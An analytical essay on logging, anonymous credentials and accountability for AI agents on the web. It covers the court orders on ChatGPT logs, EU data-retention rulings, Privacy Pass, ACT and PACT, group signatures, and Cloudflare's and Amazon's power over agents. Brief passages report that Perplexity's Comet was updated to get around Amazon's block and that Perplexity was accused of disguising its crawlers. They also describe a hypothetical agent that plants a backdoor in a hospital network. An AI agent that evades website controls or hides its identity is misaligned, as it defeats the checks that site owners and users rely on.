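OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions and the programming interface that agents use. If the woman's agent had used an OpenAI model through that interface, the company would have had to keep its prompts about her medicine because of a dispute over newspaper articles. The order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI didn't store their data.

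OpenAI appealed and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users deleted chats because they were infringing copyright. The two sides eventually agreed to end the general duty from 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

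The publishers had also been asking to read the logs, and in May 2025 they demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. In July they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed in October to hand over only those in the sample that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, as National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. He accepted three safeguards as enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order limited what the publishers could do with the material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times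 Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers needed the evidence, and nobody has reported that the case exposed an ordinary user. OpenAI also tightly controlled access, limiting copying and printing. But the studies of masked transcripts suggest that removing identifying details is the weakest of the three safeguards, so users' privacy depends mostly on the publishers and their experts obeying the court.

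The same court protected one set of AI logs when Wang refused OpenAI's request for records of the Times's own use of AI. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that Wang found the logs weren't relevant to the main issue, and that checking 80,000 entries for confidential legal material could cost the newspaper more than $1 million. Unlike the Times, which could argue about its own records in court, the people who wrote the 20 million conversations had to rely on OpenAI to argue for them.

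### Salt Typhoon

People with no legal right to see the records can also get them. Since 1994 US law has required phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can intercept calls. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into several large phone companies, and by the end of that year the officials had counted nine.

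The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about surveillance that US courts had ordered. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its spies the Americans were watching.

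According to later government advisories, the hackers entered through known flaws in network equipment, so they probably did not get in through the interception systems. The case is still a warning about any system that lets investigators search agent records. Spies would want access to it as much as the police would, and a list of past searches would show a criminal which of his agents the police had found. Chan and colleagues likewise worry that compute providers' security may be too lax to protect what they learn about their customers.

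### European limits on bulk storage

European courts have spent more than a decade deciding whether governments can make companies store records about everyone in case the police need them. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records for six months to two years of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The EU Court of Justice struck the directive down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It reasoned that such records, taken together, can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships, and that the directive covered practically the whole population without requiring any link to serious crime.

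Governments kept trying, and later rulings filled in the details:

| Case | What the Court decided |
|---|---|
| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | National laws can't require general storage of these records to fight crime either |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | General storage is allowed for a limited time against a serious threat to national security. Storage aimed at particular people or places, and of network addresses, is allowed against serious crime |
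| *SpaceNet* (2022) | A German law was unlawful even though it limited storage to ten weeks, and four weeks for location |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Governments can require general storage of network addresses even for lesser offences, if companies keep them strictly separate from other data |

The 2020 ruling also applied to hosting companies, so a law that made every European compute provider store every agent's connections would probably fail, though one that covered only which customer was using which network address might survive. The compute provider's log in the three-log example is a record of this second kind, and it is fairly harmless until somebody joins it to the other two. The Court insisted on separate storage in 2024 to prevent such joining.

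These rulings limit what governments can make companies store. Companies can still keep logs for their own reasons, subject to general data-protection law.

The EU may now try again. In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan to give police better access to data, including preparatory work on new storage rules. An expert group had recommended that such rules cover any kind of service provider that might have electronic evidence, which would include compute providers and CDNs as well as phone companies. Any new rules would still have to satisfy the Court.

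### American limits on government access

US law mainly governs when the government can obtain records, and puts few limits on what companies store. Under the Supreme Court's "third-party doctrine", people have no constitutional right to privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court applied this to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover nearly everything an agent does, because an agent works by giving information to companies.

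In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search and normally required a warrant, because the records gave a detailed picture of his life and nobody can really avoid creating them. *Chatrie*, the 2026 ruling on phones near a robbery, extended this to two hours of data that the user had agreed to share with Google.

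NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, concludes that *Chatrie* casts "serious doubt" on the third-party doctrine for digital information, but notes that the government could still argue that the doctrine covers other data, such as search engine queries. Justice Gorsuch would have gone further than the majority and treated location records as the user's own papers, even though Google was storing them. An agent's transcript on a rented server would be an even clearer example of a user's own papers held by a company.

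The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it didn't protect ChatGPT's users in a lawsuit between companies. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that Stein considered their privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phones had been secretly tapped, because users "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Less than six months later, the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument about location data in *Chatrie*. That ruling doesn't overturn Stein's decision, because he was weighing privacy against the publishers' need for evidence, not applying the Fourth Amendment. But an American's instructions to an agent may now have more protection from the police than from companies seeking evidence in a lawsuit.

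### Would narrow, short-lived logs be safe enough?

Supporters of agent records can reply that these dangers come mainly from logs that contain too much and are kept too long. If the CDN had stored only the pharmacy's domain, not the full page address, the joined records would show that Anna Reed used an online pharmacy, but not what for. Deleting logs sooner also limits what a thief or a court can obtain. A provider with 10 million sessions a day has 300 million in its logs if it deletes them after 30 days, and 3.65 billion if it keeps them for a year.

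The card study partly supports this reply. Ten vaguely described purchases singled out far more people than four did, so storing fewer events may protect people better than making the details of many events less precise. Thirty days of logs would contain one refill by the woman's agent, while a year's would contain twelve. But short storage does little to protect the user of a busy agent. Jeong and colleagues' research agents visited dozens of sites to answer a single question, so even one day's log could be revealing. The EU Court of Justice was likewise not persuaded that Germany's storage periods of four and ten weeks gave people enough protection.

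A legal order can also override a deletion date. OpenAI's users had a 30-day limit until a judge suspended it, partly because deletion itself looked suspicious. Real-time checks that leave no log avoid this problem, because an order to keep logs has no effect on data that a company never stores. However, these checks miss harm spread over many sessions.

Harm that takes a long time to appear is harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. If the agent is biased, people may notice only after years, and perhaps only by comparing many employers. Under a 30-day limit, the records needed to show the bias would already have been deleted.

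However, a CDN or a compute provider never had most of that evidence. To show that a hiring agent is biased, an investigator needs the applications, the agent's reasons and the decisions, which the employer and the agent's operator have. A law could require the employer and the operator to keep those records for years without requiring anything of the CDN or the compute provider. Chan and colleagues favour collecting more data where an agent's work is riskier, which would mean long storage for agents that hire people or trade shares, and short storage for agents that reorder prescriptions.

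This arrangement works less well against somebody who causes delayed harm on purpose. Suppose a criminal's self-hosted agent breaks into a hospital's network, installs a hidden way back in, and does nothing else for eight months. The criminal won't keep a log for investigators, and by the time the hospital discovers the break-in, a compute provider with a 30-day limit will have deleted its record of who rented the server. Keeping that record for a year would reveal much less about people than keeping their traffic, but the provider would have to keep it for every customer.

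## Can agents be held to account without identifying their users?

A website can limit or withdraw a visitor's access, or it can identify the visitor and go to the police. Anonymous credentials are cryptographic tokens that prove a fact about their holder without naming them. They let a website limit visitors it can't identify, but most designs don't let anyone trace those visitors.

### Cloudflare's three-way trade-off

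In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that a system for controlling access to the web can have only two of three properties: decentralisation (no single gatekeeper decides who takes part), anonymity (websites don't learn who their visitors are) and accountability (misbehaviour has lasting consequences for whoever is responsible).

The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous. Anyone can open most websites without an account, and a blocked visitor can return from a new network address.

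Buttons such as "Log in with Google" let a website hold a visitor accountable by permanently banning their account. But the website learns who the visitor is, and the login company learns which websites that person uses.

Anonymity with accountability is the rarest pair. A national agency could provide both by giving every adult one anonymous pass and cancelling the pass of anyone who misused it. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system in which the same party is both anonymous and accountable, and thinks one would probably need central rules and enforcement. The closest precedent it gives is the certificate system that lets browsers check they have reached the genuine website. Rules and public logs help hold the companies that issue certificates to account, but the system makes websites accountable rather than their visitors.

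Cloudflare's claim that no system can combine the three properties is an observation. Cloudflare does not define the properties exactly or prove that they cannot be combined, and it is helping to build a system that is meant to have all three.

The argument behind the claim is still a good one, but it shows only that somebody has to vouch for visitors and doesn't rule out having several parties do so. Blocking an anonymous visitor achieves nothing if he can easily return as somebody new, so access has to depend on something scarce, and somebody has to vouch that the visitor has it.

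### How Privacy Pass works

Privacy Pass is the most widely used system of this kind. Cloudflare alone handles billions of its tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' network addresses. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, divide the work among four roles. Suppose the woman who takes an antidepressant uses the commercial agent service agents.example, and her agent wants to read about side effects on a health website:

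| Role | What it does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Asks for access | The woman's agent |
| Attester | Checks something about the client | agents.example, which knows she is a paying customer |
| Issuer | Signs tokens for clients that pass the check | A company the health website trusts |
| Origin | Accepts tokens in return for access | The health website |

The website asks for a token from a particular issuer. If the agent has none left, agents.example confirms that the woman is a customer and hasn't used up her allowance, which might be 100 tokens an hour. The issuer then signs a new token, and the agent passes it to the website. The website checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used the token before.

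The website learns that an attester approved this visitor, but not who she is or whether she has visited before. Agents.example knows her name but can't recognise her tokens when a website receives them. This holds even if the website, the issuer and the attester compare their records of the tokens.

### A blind signature in small numbers

The issuer can't recognise the token because it signs the token without seeing it. David Chaum, who invented these "blind" signatures in the 1980s, compared them to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the sheet inside.

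In one common version, the issuer publishes two numbers, for example *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and keeps a third, *d* = 7, secret. After each calculation, everyone divides by 33 and keeps only the remainder. The issuer chose these numbers so that raising any whole number from 0 to 32 to the power 3 and then to the power 7, or in the reverse order, gives back the original number.

The agent picks the message 5, which will identify its token, and a secret blinding factor, 2:

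```
Blind:    5 × 2³ = 40         remainder 7    agent sends 7
Sign:     7⁷ = 823,543        remainder 28   issuer returns 28
Unblind:  28 ÷ 2 = 14                        agent keeps 14
Check:    14³ = 2,744         remainder 5    website accepts 5 and 14
```

Unblinding works because the agent multiplied its message by 2³. When the issuer raises that product to the power 7, the 2³ turns back into 2, so the agent can divide it out. This leaves the issuer's signature on 5, which anyone can check with the public numbers.

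The issuer's records contain a 7 and a 28, while the token that reaches the website contains a 5 and a 14. The issuer can't work out one pair from the other, because its records fit other tokens equally well. If a different agent had picked the message 4 and the blinding factor 10, it would also have sent 7, since 4 × 10³ = 4,000 leaves remainder 7. It would have received the same 28 and unblinded it to 16, which is a valid signature on 4. Every possible message has a blinding factor that turns it into 7, so the issuer couldn't determine which message it had signed even with unlimited computing power.

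Real systems use far larger numbers. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret from that, but nobody has a practical way to factor a well-chosen *n* of more than 600 digits. The message is also a long random string, so two agents will almost never pick the same one.

Blinding protects only the token itself. Davidson and colleagues warn that a network address can still identify a client, and that clients may need a service such as Tor to hide it. A dishonest issuer could also sign each client's tokens with a different key, which would reveal whose tokens they were.

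### Newer credentials, and what they can limit

With basic Privacy Pass, the client needs a new signature for every visit. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the client gets one credential and generates its own tokens from it, up to a fixed number for each website. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) found in tests that the issuer's server took about 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential good for 1,000 visits, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 separate tokens of an older type. But checking each visit takes longer with ARC. The client can use its tokens at the same time and on different websites, and nobody can link them unless the client exceeds the limit.

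Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. In *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), an agent with 100 credits that spends one gives up its whole credential and gets back a new one with 99. The agent proves that it has enough credits without revealing how many, because an unusual balance would make it recognisable. A website can charge more credits for requests that use more resources. It can also refuse to return a new credential, which ends the agent's access.

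Both designs limit how much one credential can do, but how many credentials one person can get depends on whoever checks the applicants.

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to let many organisations do that checking. Trouton (2025), of Google, invited a web-standards group to discuss the idea in December 2025, and engineers worked out a design at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office in May 2026. Cloudflare announced the project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify that June (The Next Web, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*).

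Mozilla (2026) describes how PACT would work. An "Anchor" is any organisation that knows something scarce about a user, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. The Anchor gives the user's browser anonymous endorsements. A "Moderator", which sets the limits for one or more websites, exchanges an endorsement for a credential that it can top up after good behaviour and run down after bad. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts vouched for the user, but not which one. This protects privacy because an endorsement from, say, an addiction clinic's website would itself be revealing.

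PACT also covers agents. According to Schlesinger (2026), the workshop regarded an AI agent in a browser as another piece of software acting for a user. An agent could carry its user's credentials, so the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. Alternatively, an operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its agents.

| System | What a website can limit | Can it cut off one client? | Status |
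|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | The number of visits, through the number of tokens each user gets | No | Published in 2024 and in wide use |
| ARC | Visits to each website per credential | No | The draft of its cryptography expired in September 2026 |
| ACT | Credits spent, with one request at a time per credential | Yes, while answering a request | Draft, with a public demonstration |
| PACT | Activity across all the websites that share a Moderator | Yes, while answering a request | Early drafts |

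None of the newer systems is ready for general use. The IETF lists *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) as a "dead" working group document. ACT has better prospects, since Cloudflare and Google have explored using it to limit AI agents, according to *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger). PACT's designers submitted drafts to the IETF in July under the name MoLE, short for "moderation of unlinkable endorsements". When the IETF created a mailing list for MoLE, it had not yet assigned the work to a formal group. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) confirmed at the end of July that websites couldn't yet use PACT.

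### Why anonymity gets in the way of stopping an agent

Suppose the man with the forged opioid prescription collects 100 basic Privacy Pass tokens for his agent, which opens a new account under a false name at each pharmacy. The third pharmacy spots the forgery and refuses the order. The agent still has 97 tokens, which look like everyone else's. The issuer could cancel them only by changing its key, which would also cancel every other user's tokens. ARC has the same problem until the agent reaches its limit.

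With ACT or PACT, the third pharmacy could keep the agent's credential and not return a new one, but it would have to decide this while answering the request. If a doctor reports two weeks later that she never wrote the prescription, it is too late, because the agent has since exchanged its credential many times and nobody can tell which current credential descends from the one used for the forged order. Cloudflare acknowledges a related difficulty: attacks often become visible only over many requests, while the decision to cut off a client is based on one. Deducting more credits for suspicious requests helps somewhat, because the deductions add up even though the website can't see the total.

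Anonymity also removes the evidence that investigators would use to find the forger. The pharmacy can't find out from agents.example whose token it received, because agents.example doesn't know either. Ten anonymous orders might come from one agent or from ten, so nobody can use the tokens to count an agent's copies or confirm that they have all stopped.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) describe a design in which a bot's operator registers with an attester, which might check that the operator is a real company or charge it $100. Websites then learn only which attester approved the bot. They can limit each bot's requests, but they can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what one bot has done. Rescorla and Barnes say they designed it this way to make it hard for websites to discriminate against individual bots.

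These systems can still limit an agent that nobody can trace. If an agent copies itself along with its ACT credential, the copies together get no more access than a single agent would. They have to share one balance and take turns, because the website rejects a credential that another copy has already spent.

A shared Moderator could also limit a user's activity across websites, which Hashed User IDs can't do because they differ from one website to the next. If forty pharmacies used the same Moderator, it could allow each credential five orders a day across all of them. The forger would then need eight credentials to place forty orders in a day, and the woman with one monthly refill would never notice the limit. How hard it is to get eight credentials depends on the Anchors. Mozilla points out that a Moderator must give every newcomer the same initial access, since any difference would reveal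 which Anchor had vouched for them. The limit therefore has to be strict enough for newcomers vouched for by the Anchor that is easiest to fool.

Other records may still lead to the forger, such as his server's address, his payments or a log at agents.example. A canary search would work just as well with anonymous tokens. Anonymous credentials protect the woman from the websites she visits, but give her little protection from the company that runs her agent.

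### Identities that stay hidden until an incident

Some cryptographic designs allow tracing but keep it locked away. The best known is the group signature, which Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Applied to agents, it could work like this:

1. A registrar checks each user's identity and gives the user's agent its own signing key.
2. The agent signs its requests. Each signature contains the user's identity in encrypted form, with a proof that the signer is a registered member and that the encrypted identity is the right one.
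3. The website checks the signature with a single public key for the whole group. It learns that some member signed, and can't tell whether two signatures come from the same member.
4. After an incident, whoever holds a separate "opening key" decrypts the identity in the signature concerned.

Unlike Privacy Pass, this lets investigators identify the signer even months later, provided that the pharmacy kept the signature. However, the holder of the opening key could identify every signer at any time. Designers can reduce this danger by splitting the key among several parties so that none can use it alone.

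A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with a curve. Suppose the opening key is the number 7, and any three of five parties should be able to use it. The designer picks a curve that starts at 7, such as 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², and gives each party one point on it:

| Party | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three parties can work out where it starts. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Infinitely many such curves pass through any two points. Real systems use remainders here too, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key. The parties don't need to put the key together. Each can apply its share to one signature and pass on the result, so opening the forger's signature doesn't give anyone the means to open the woman's.

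The five shares might go to a court, a data-protection authority, a civil-liberties group, an association of websites and a company that operates agents. The threshold has to balance abuse against delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each party has a 10% chance of being corrupt or hacked and a 90% chance of answering an urgent request within a day, independently of the others:

| Shares needed | Chance that enough parties are corrupt or hacked | Chance that enough parties answer in a day |
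|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five shares would protect users less than it seems to, because the parties wouldn't really be independent. The court and the data-protection authority belong to the same state, which would need only one more share and could probably order the company to supply it. If all five parties were in one country, a new law could compel them to cooperate and keep it secret. Spreading them across several countries would make this harder but would also slow down legitimate requests. The company and the websites' association both have commercial reasons to want to identify their customers. If the parties run the same software, a single flaw could expose all five shares.

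Three colluding parties could open signatures in secret, since they would need only copies of them. They could also open any signature that a website had kept, even from years earlier. A rule that a judge must approve each opening therefore depends on the parties' willingness to refuse without that approval.

Opening a signature might not lead to the forger. It reveals the name he registered under, which could be stolen, and wouldn't automatically lead investigators to his other orders. In some variants, the parties can release a value that picks out all of one member's signatures. Releasing it would let every pharmacy block him, but would also expose everything else he had done with the same key.

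A few designs avoid key holders by using mathematics to weaken a user's anonymity automatically when he breaks a rule. In a form of digital cash that Chaum and two colleagues proposed in 1988, a coin keeps its owner anonymous if he spends it once but reveals who he is if he spends it twice. ARC has a milder version, in which tokens beyond the limit become linkable to one another. Nobody can abuse such a mechanism to open innocent people's records, and it works without waiting for a court. But it responds only to things that software can count, so it cannot detect offences such as forging a prescription.

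PACT has no opening key. Its designers want a user's visits to stay unlinkable whatever the companies involved decide later, and the IETF's *MoLE Architecture* (2026) aims to preserve privacy even if those companies collude. An opening key would make that impossible, because it lets parties identify someone if enough of them act together.

### When websites start to demand more

Cloudflare admits that a system built to prove one thing about a visitor can later require proof of other things. A Privacy Pass token might now show that a visitor solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots. The same mathematics could prove that the visitor has an approved device, or an account with Apple or Google. If websites required that proof, people with old phones or less common software would lose access, even though every check was anonymous.

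Technology companies have already tried to use devices this way. Google's Web Environment Integrity, which it dropped in 2023, would have told websites which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using, so that they could decide which to accept. In 2022, Apple began using Privacy Pass to vouch for people with Apple devices, through a feature called Private Access Tokens. Mozilla credits the tokens with protecting users from tracking, but objects that they tie access to expensive hardware and to the manufacturer's rules about acceptable software. Someone who had built their own computer to run a self-hosted agent could not pass either check, however well the agent behaved.

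Cloudflare proposes judging any new system by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. If approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works, Cloudflare writes, "we should stop". It also wants browsers to show users what a website is asking them to prove, and to block abusive requests. Websites can fingerprint visitors without telling them, so a visible request would at least be easier to challenge.

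Under PACT's technical safeguards, a website should learn only whether a visitor is within its limit. The site can accept many kinds of Anchor, so people without an approved phone could use a subscription or an old email account instead. Visitors with no endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in, as they do now.

However, the mathematics doesn't require a Moderator to accept many Anchors. It could trust only two phone manufacturers, and hiding which of them vouched for a visitor wouldn't help people who have neither phone. PACT's privacy rules may encourage this, because every newcomer gets the same initial access and a Moderator that removes weaker Anchors can give everyone else more. Mozilla recognises that websites may be cautious about which Anchors they accept if they can't tell which ones let in abusers. It suggests encrypted scoring that would show how much abuse came through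 each Anchor without identifying any visitor, so a small but careful Anchor could show that it lets in little abuse.

Cloudflare's main defence of anonymous credentials is that websites already demand logins, block VPNs and fingerprint browsers, so refusing to build the credentials wouldn't keep the web open. That is a good reason to prefer them to what websites do now, but it is less reassuring about how they might be used later, because Cloudflare's test is a promise and not part of any protocol. By the time a system failed the test, millions of websites might depend on it, and Cloudflare couldn't make them stop using it.

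## Does visibility concentrate knowledge and power in a few companies?

Anonymous credentials can hide a user's identity from websites, but someone still has to decide which credentials and agents to accept. A few companies handle much of the hosting, traffic and payments that agents need, so their decisions can affect much of the web.

### How large the largest companies are

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports cloud hosting figures from the market-research company Synergy. For CDNs, *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) and an earlier W3Techs count (2025) measure the share of websites, while *Requests via CDN* (2026) measures the share of page requests. The card figures come from the US Department of Justice's 2024 antitrust complaint against Visa.

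| Market | Largest companies | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Businesses' worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 |
| CDNs, by website | Cloudflare 23.9%, Amazon 1.6%, Fastly 0.9%, Akamai 0.8% | All websites, in July 2026 for Cloudflare and December 2025 for the others |
| CDNs, by request | Cloudflare 22%, Fastly 6%, Amazon 5% | Page requests to about 190,000 websites, second quarter of 2026 |
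| Card networks | Visa over 60%, Mastercard under 25% | Debit-card transactions in the United States |

W3Techs also puts Cloudflare's share at 83.9%, but that figure excludes the roughly 70% of websites where W3Techs identified no CDN. Among the 1,000 most popular sites with a known CDN, Cloudflare's share is 60.5%.

None of these figures is a count of agents. A self-hosted agent may run on a server that costs a few dollars a month, so it barely affects cloud spending, and small hosting companies may host a larger share of these agents than their share of the whole market.

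The table also understates concentration, because some companies operate in several markets. Amazon rents out servers, runs a CDN and owns a huge online shop with a pharmacy. If the woman's agent ran on an Amazon server and ordered her antidepressant from Amazon, one company would have her hosting account, her prescription and her card number. Anthropic, best known as a model provider, has also entered Synergy's top ten cloud companies, with 2% of the market.

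### Why better detection means knowing more

Suppose the forger's agent sends its forty orders to forty pharmacies. A CDN can notice the repetition only if it serves at least two of the pharmacies. If pharmacies choose CDNs the way other websites do, Cloudflare would serve about ten and would almost certainly serve at least two. Fastly would have about a 5% chance of serving at least two.

More generally, if *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the CDNs' shares of all websites:

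```
chance that two random websites use the same CDN
    = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...
```

Cloudflare alone contributes 0.239², or about 5.7%. If ten companies split its share equally, they would together contribute about 0.57%. Competition authorities also measure market concentration by adding up squared market shares. So the more concentrated the CDN market is by this measure, the more often a single company can connect what happens on two websites.

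The same calculation applies to innocent people. If the woman visits forty websites in a month, Cloudflare probably carries her traffic to about ten of them, which might include a clinic and a divorce lawyer.

A large company can also cut an agent off from many websites at once, which helps when copies are spreading. But a mistake can shut a lawful agent out of nearly a quarter of the web. The company might learn too much, exclude agents unfairly, or have an outage that takes its customers' websites offline, and these dangers need different remedies.

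### Knowledge gathered in one place

Cloudflare handles enough traffic to estimate the market shares of search engines, including ones that aren't its customers. It publishes these estimates every quarter, using the referer header, which tells a website which page a visitor came from. The totals are useful to researchers and don't identify anyone. But a CDN could use similar methods to learn which agents are gaining users and which shops they buy from, while selling its own services for agents.

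Amazon has already been accused of using such knowledge against businesses it serves. In 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using independent sellers' private sales data to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use the data this way. That case concerned a marketplace, but any intermediary that runs its own agents would have a similar incentive. Chan and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest if one company's agents provide services that separate agencies regulate, such as financial and legal advice.

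### Power to exclude lawful agents

Payment companies can get a lawful product removed from a shop without a ruling from a court or regulator. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the PC games shop Steam, removed some sexual games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller shop, Itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. The Australian campaign group Collective Shout had urged payment companies to act because the shops sold games that depicted rape and incest.

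Mastercard said it allowed all lawful purchases and had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule on transactions that could damage the brand, and that Mastercard had not spoken to Valve directly despite a request. Each company could therefore attribute the decision to another. An agent that bought legal adult games could lose its Visa approval or its Mastercard token in the same way, and its operator might struggle to find out whom to appeal to.

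Shops can exclude agents too, as Amazon has tried to do with Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, but then changed course. According to Amazon's complaint, as PPC Land reports, Amazon introduced a technical barrier to Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it.

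Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a customer's behalf. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet from making purchases on Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the anti-hacking law applies to the person who accesses a computer. The judges decided that this person was the customer and that Comet's assistant was "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

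The ruling covered only "access" under the federal hacking law and its Californian counterpart, and did not give agents a general right to use websites. In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

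Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September, with the case back in the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords.

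Amazon has good reason to want to know when an agent is using a customer's account, because unexpected activity could also come from a thief. But it also has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its own pages, where it can recommend products and show advertisements. If Comet and Muse identified themselves, they would meet one of Amazon's objections, but Amazon could then block them much more easily. Identifiers therefore give websites more power over agents, including agents their own customers have chosen.

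### When one company fails

On 18 November 2025 many websites that use Cloudflare began showing error pages. The outage lasted nearly six hours and affected ChatGPT and Spotify, according to DemandSage, though most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

The fault was in Cloudflare's system for detecting bots. Engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. This doubled the size of a file that the bot-detection software loaded every few minutes. The file was now larger than the software allowed, so the software crashed and stopped passing on visitors' requests.

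Some customers were on an older version of Cloudflare's system, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Scores normally run from 1, for a visitor that is almost certainly automated, to 99, and zero means Cloudflare hasn't computed a score. Websites that block likely bots by refusing every score below a certain number therefore turned away people as well. Some website owners switched Cloudflare off to get back online, which also removed its protection against attacks.

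Any widely used check on agents could fail like this, so its designer has to decide what should happen when it does. If the system lets every request through, an attacker has a reason to break the check. If it blocks every request, a software bug can block the woman's agent at thousands of pharmacies at once, so that it can't reorder her medicine. A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, lasted only about 25 minutes but affected customers accounting for roughly 28% of the company's web traffic.

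### Cloudflare's list of approved agents

Cloudflare decides which bots and agents count as "Verified". It also sells tools for blocking them, hosts agents for developers, and has begun offering identities and wallets to agents.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but criticises how Cloudflare uses them. To get on Cloudflare's list, a developer has to apply, meet the company's policies and generate enough traffic, which a self-hosted agent that visits one pharmacy a month would never do. Cloudflare also removes entries whose traffic stops. Agent Community accepts that these rules keep the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but argues that they also make Cloudflare a gatekeeper and put new or specialised agents at a disadvantage.

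In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the company's crawlers to its standard blocking rules. It accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to collect pages from websites that had forbidden this. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused requests made for users with crawling, and had attributed another company's traffic to it. Cloudflare had evidence from new websites it had set up to test Perplexity's behavior. But Cloudflare investigated the case, decided it and sold the tools that enforced the decision, and Perplexity had no independent body to appeal to.

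PACT, the plan for anonymous tokens that many organisations could issue, raised similar concerns. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* noted that Cloudflare's announcement didn't explain who would issue the tokens, and suggested that control could shift from individual websites to browsers and infrastructure companies. Mozilla's account of PACT partly answers these concerns, but each Moderator would still choose which organisations to trust.

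Cloudflare says open standards should prevent this concentration. It wants websites to decide which token issuers to trust, and writes that "no single gatekeeper should control participation". Website owners also choose whether to block agents, and can check a Web Bot Auth signature without buying anything from Cloudflare.

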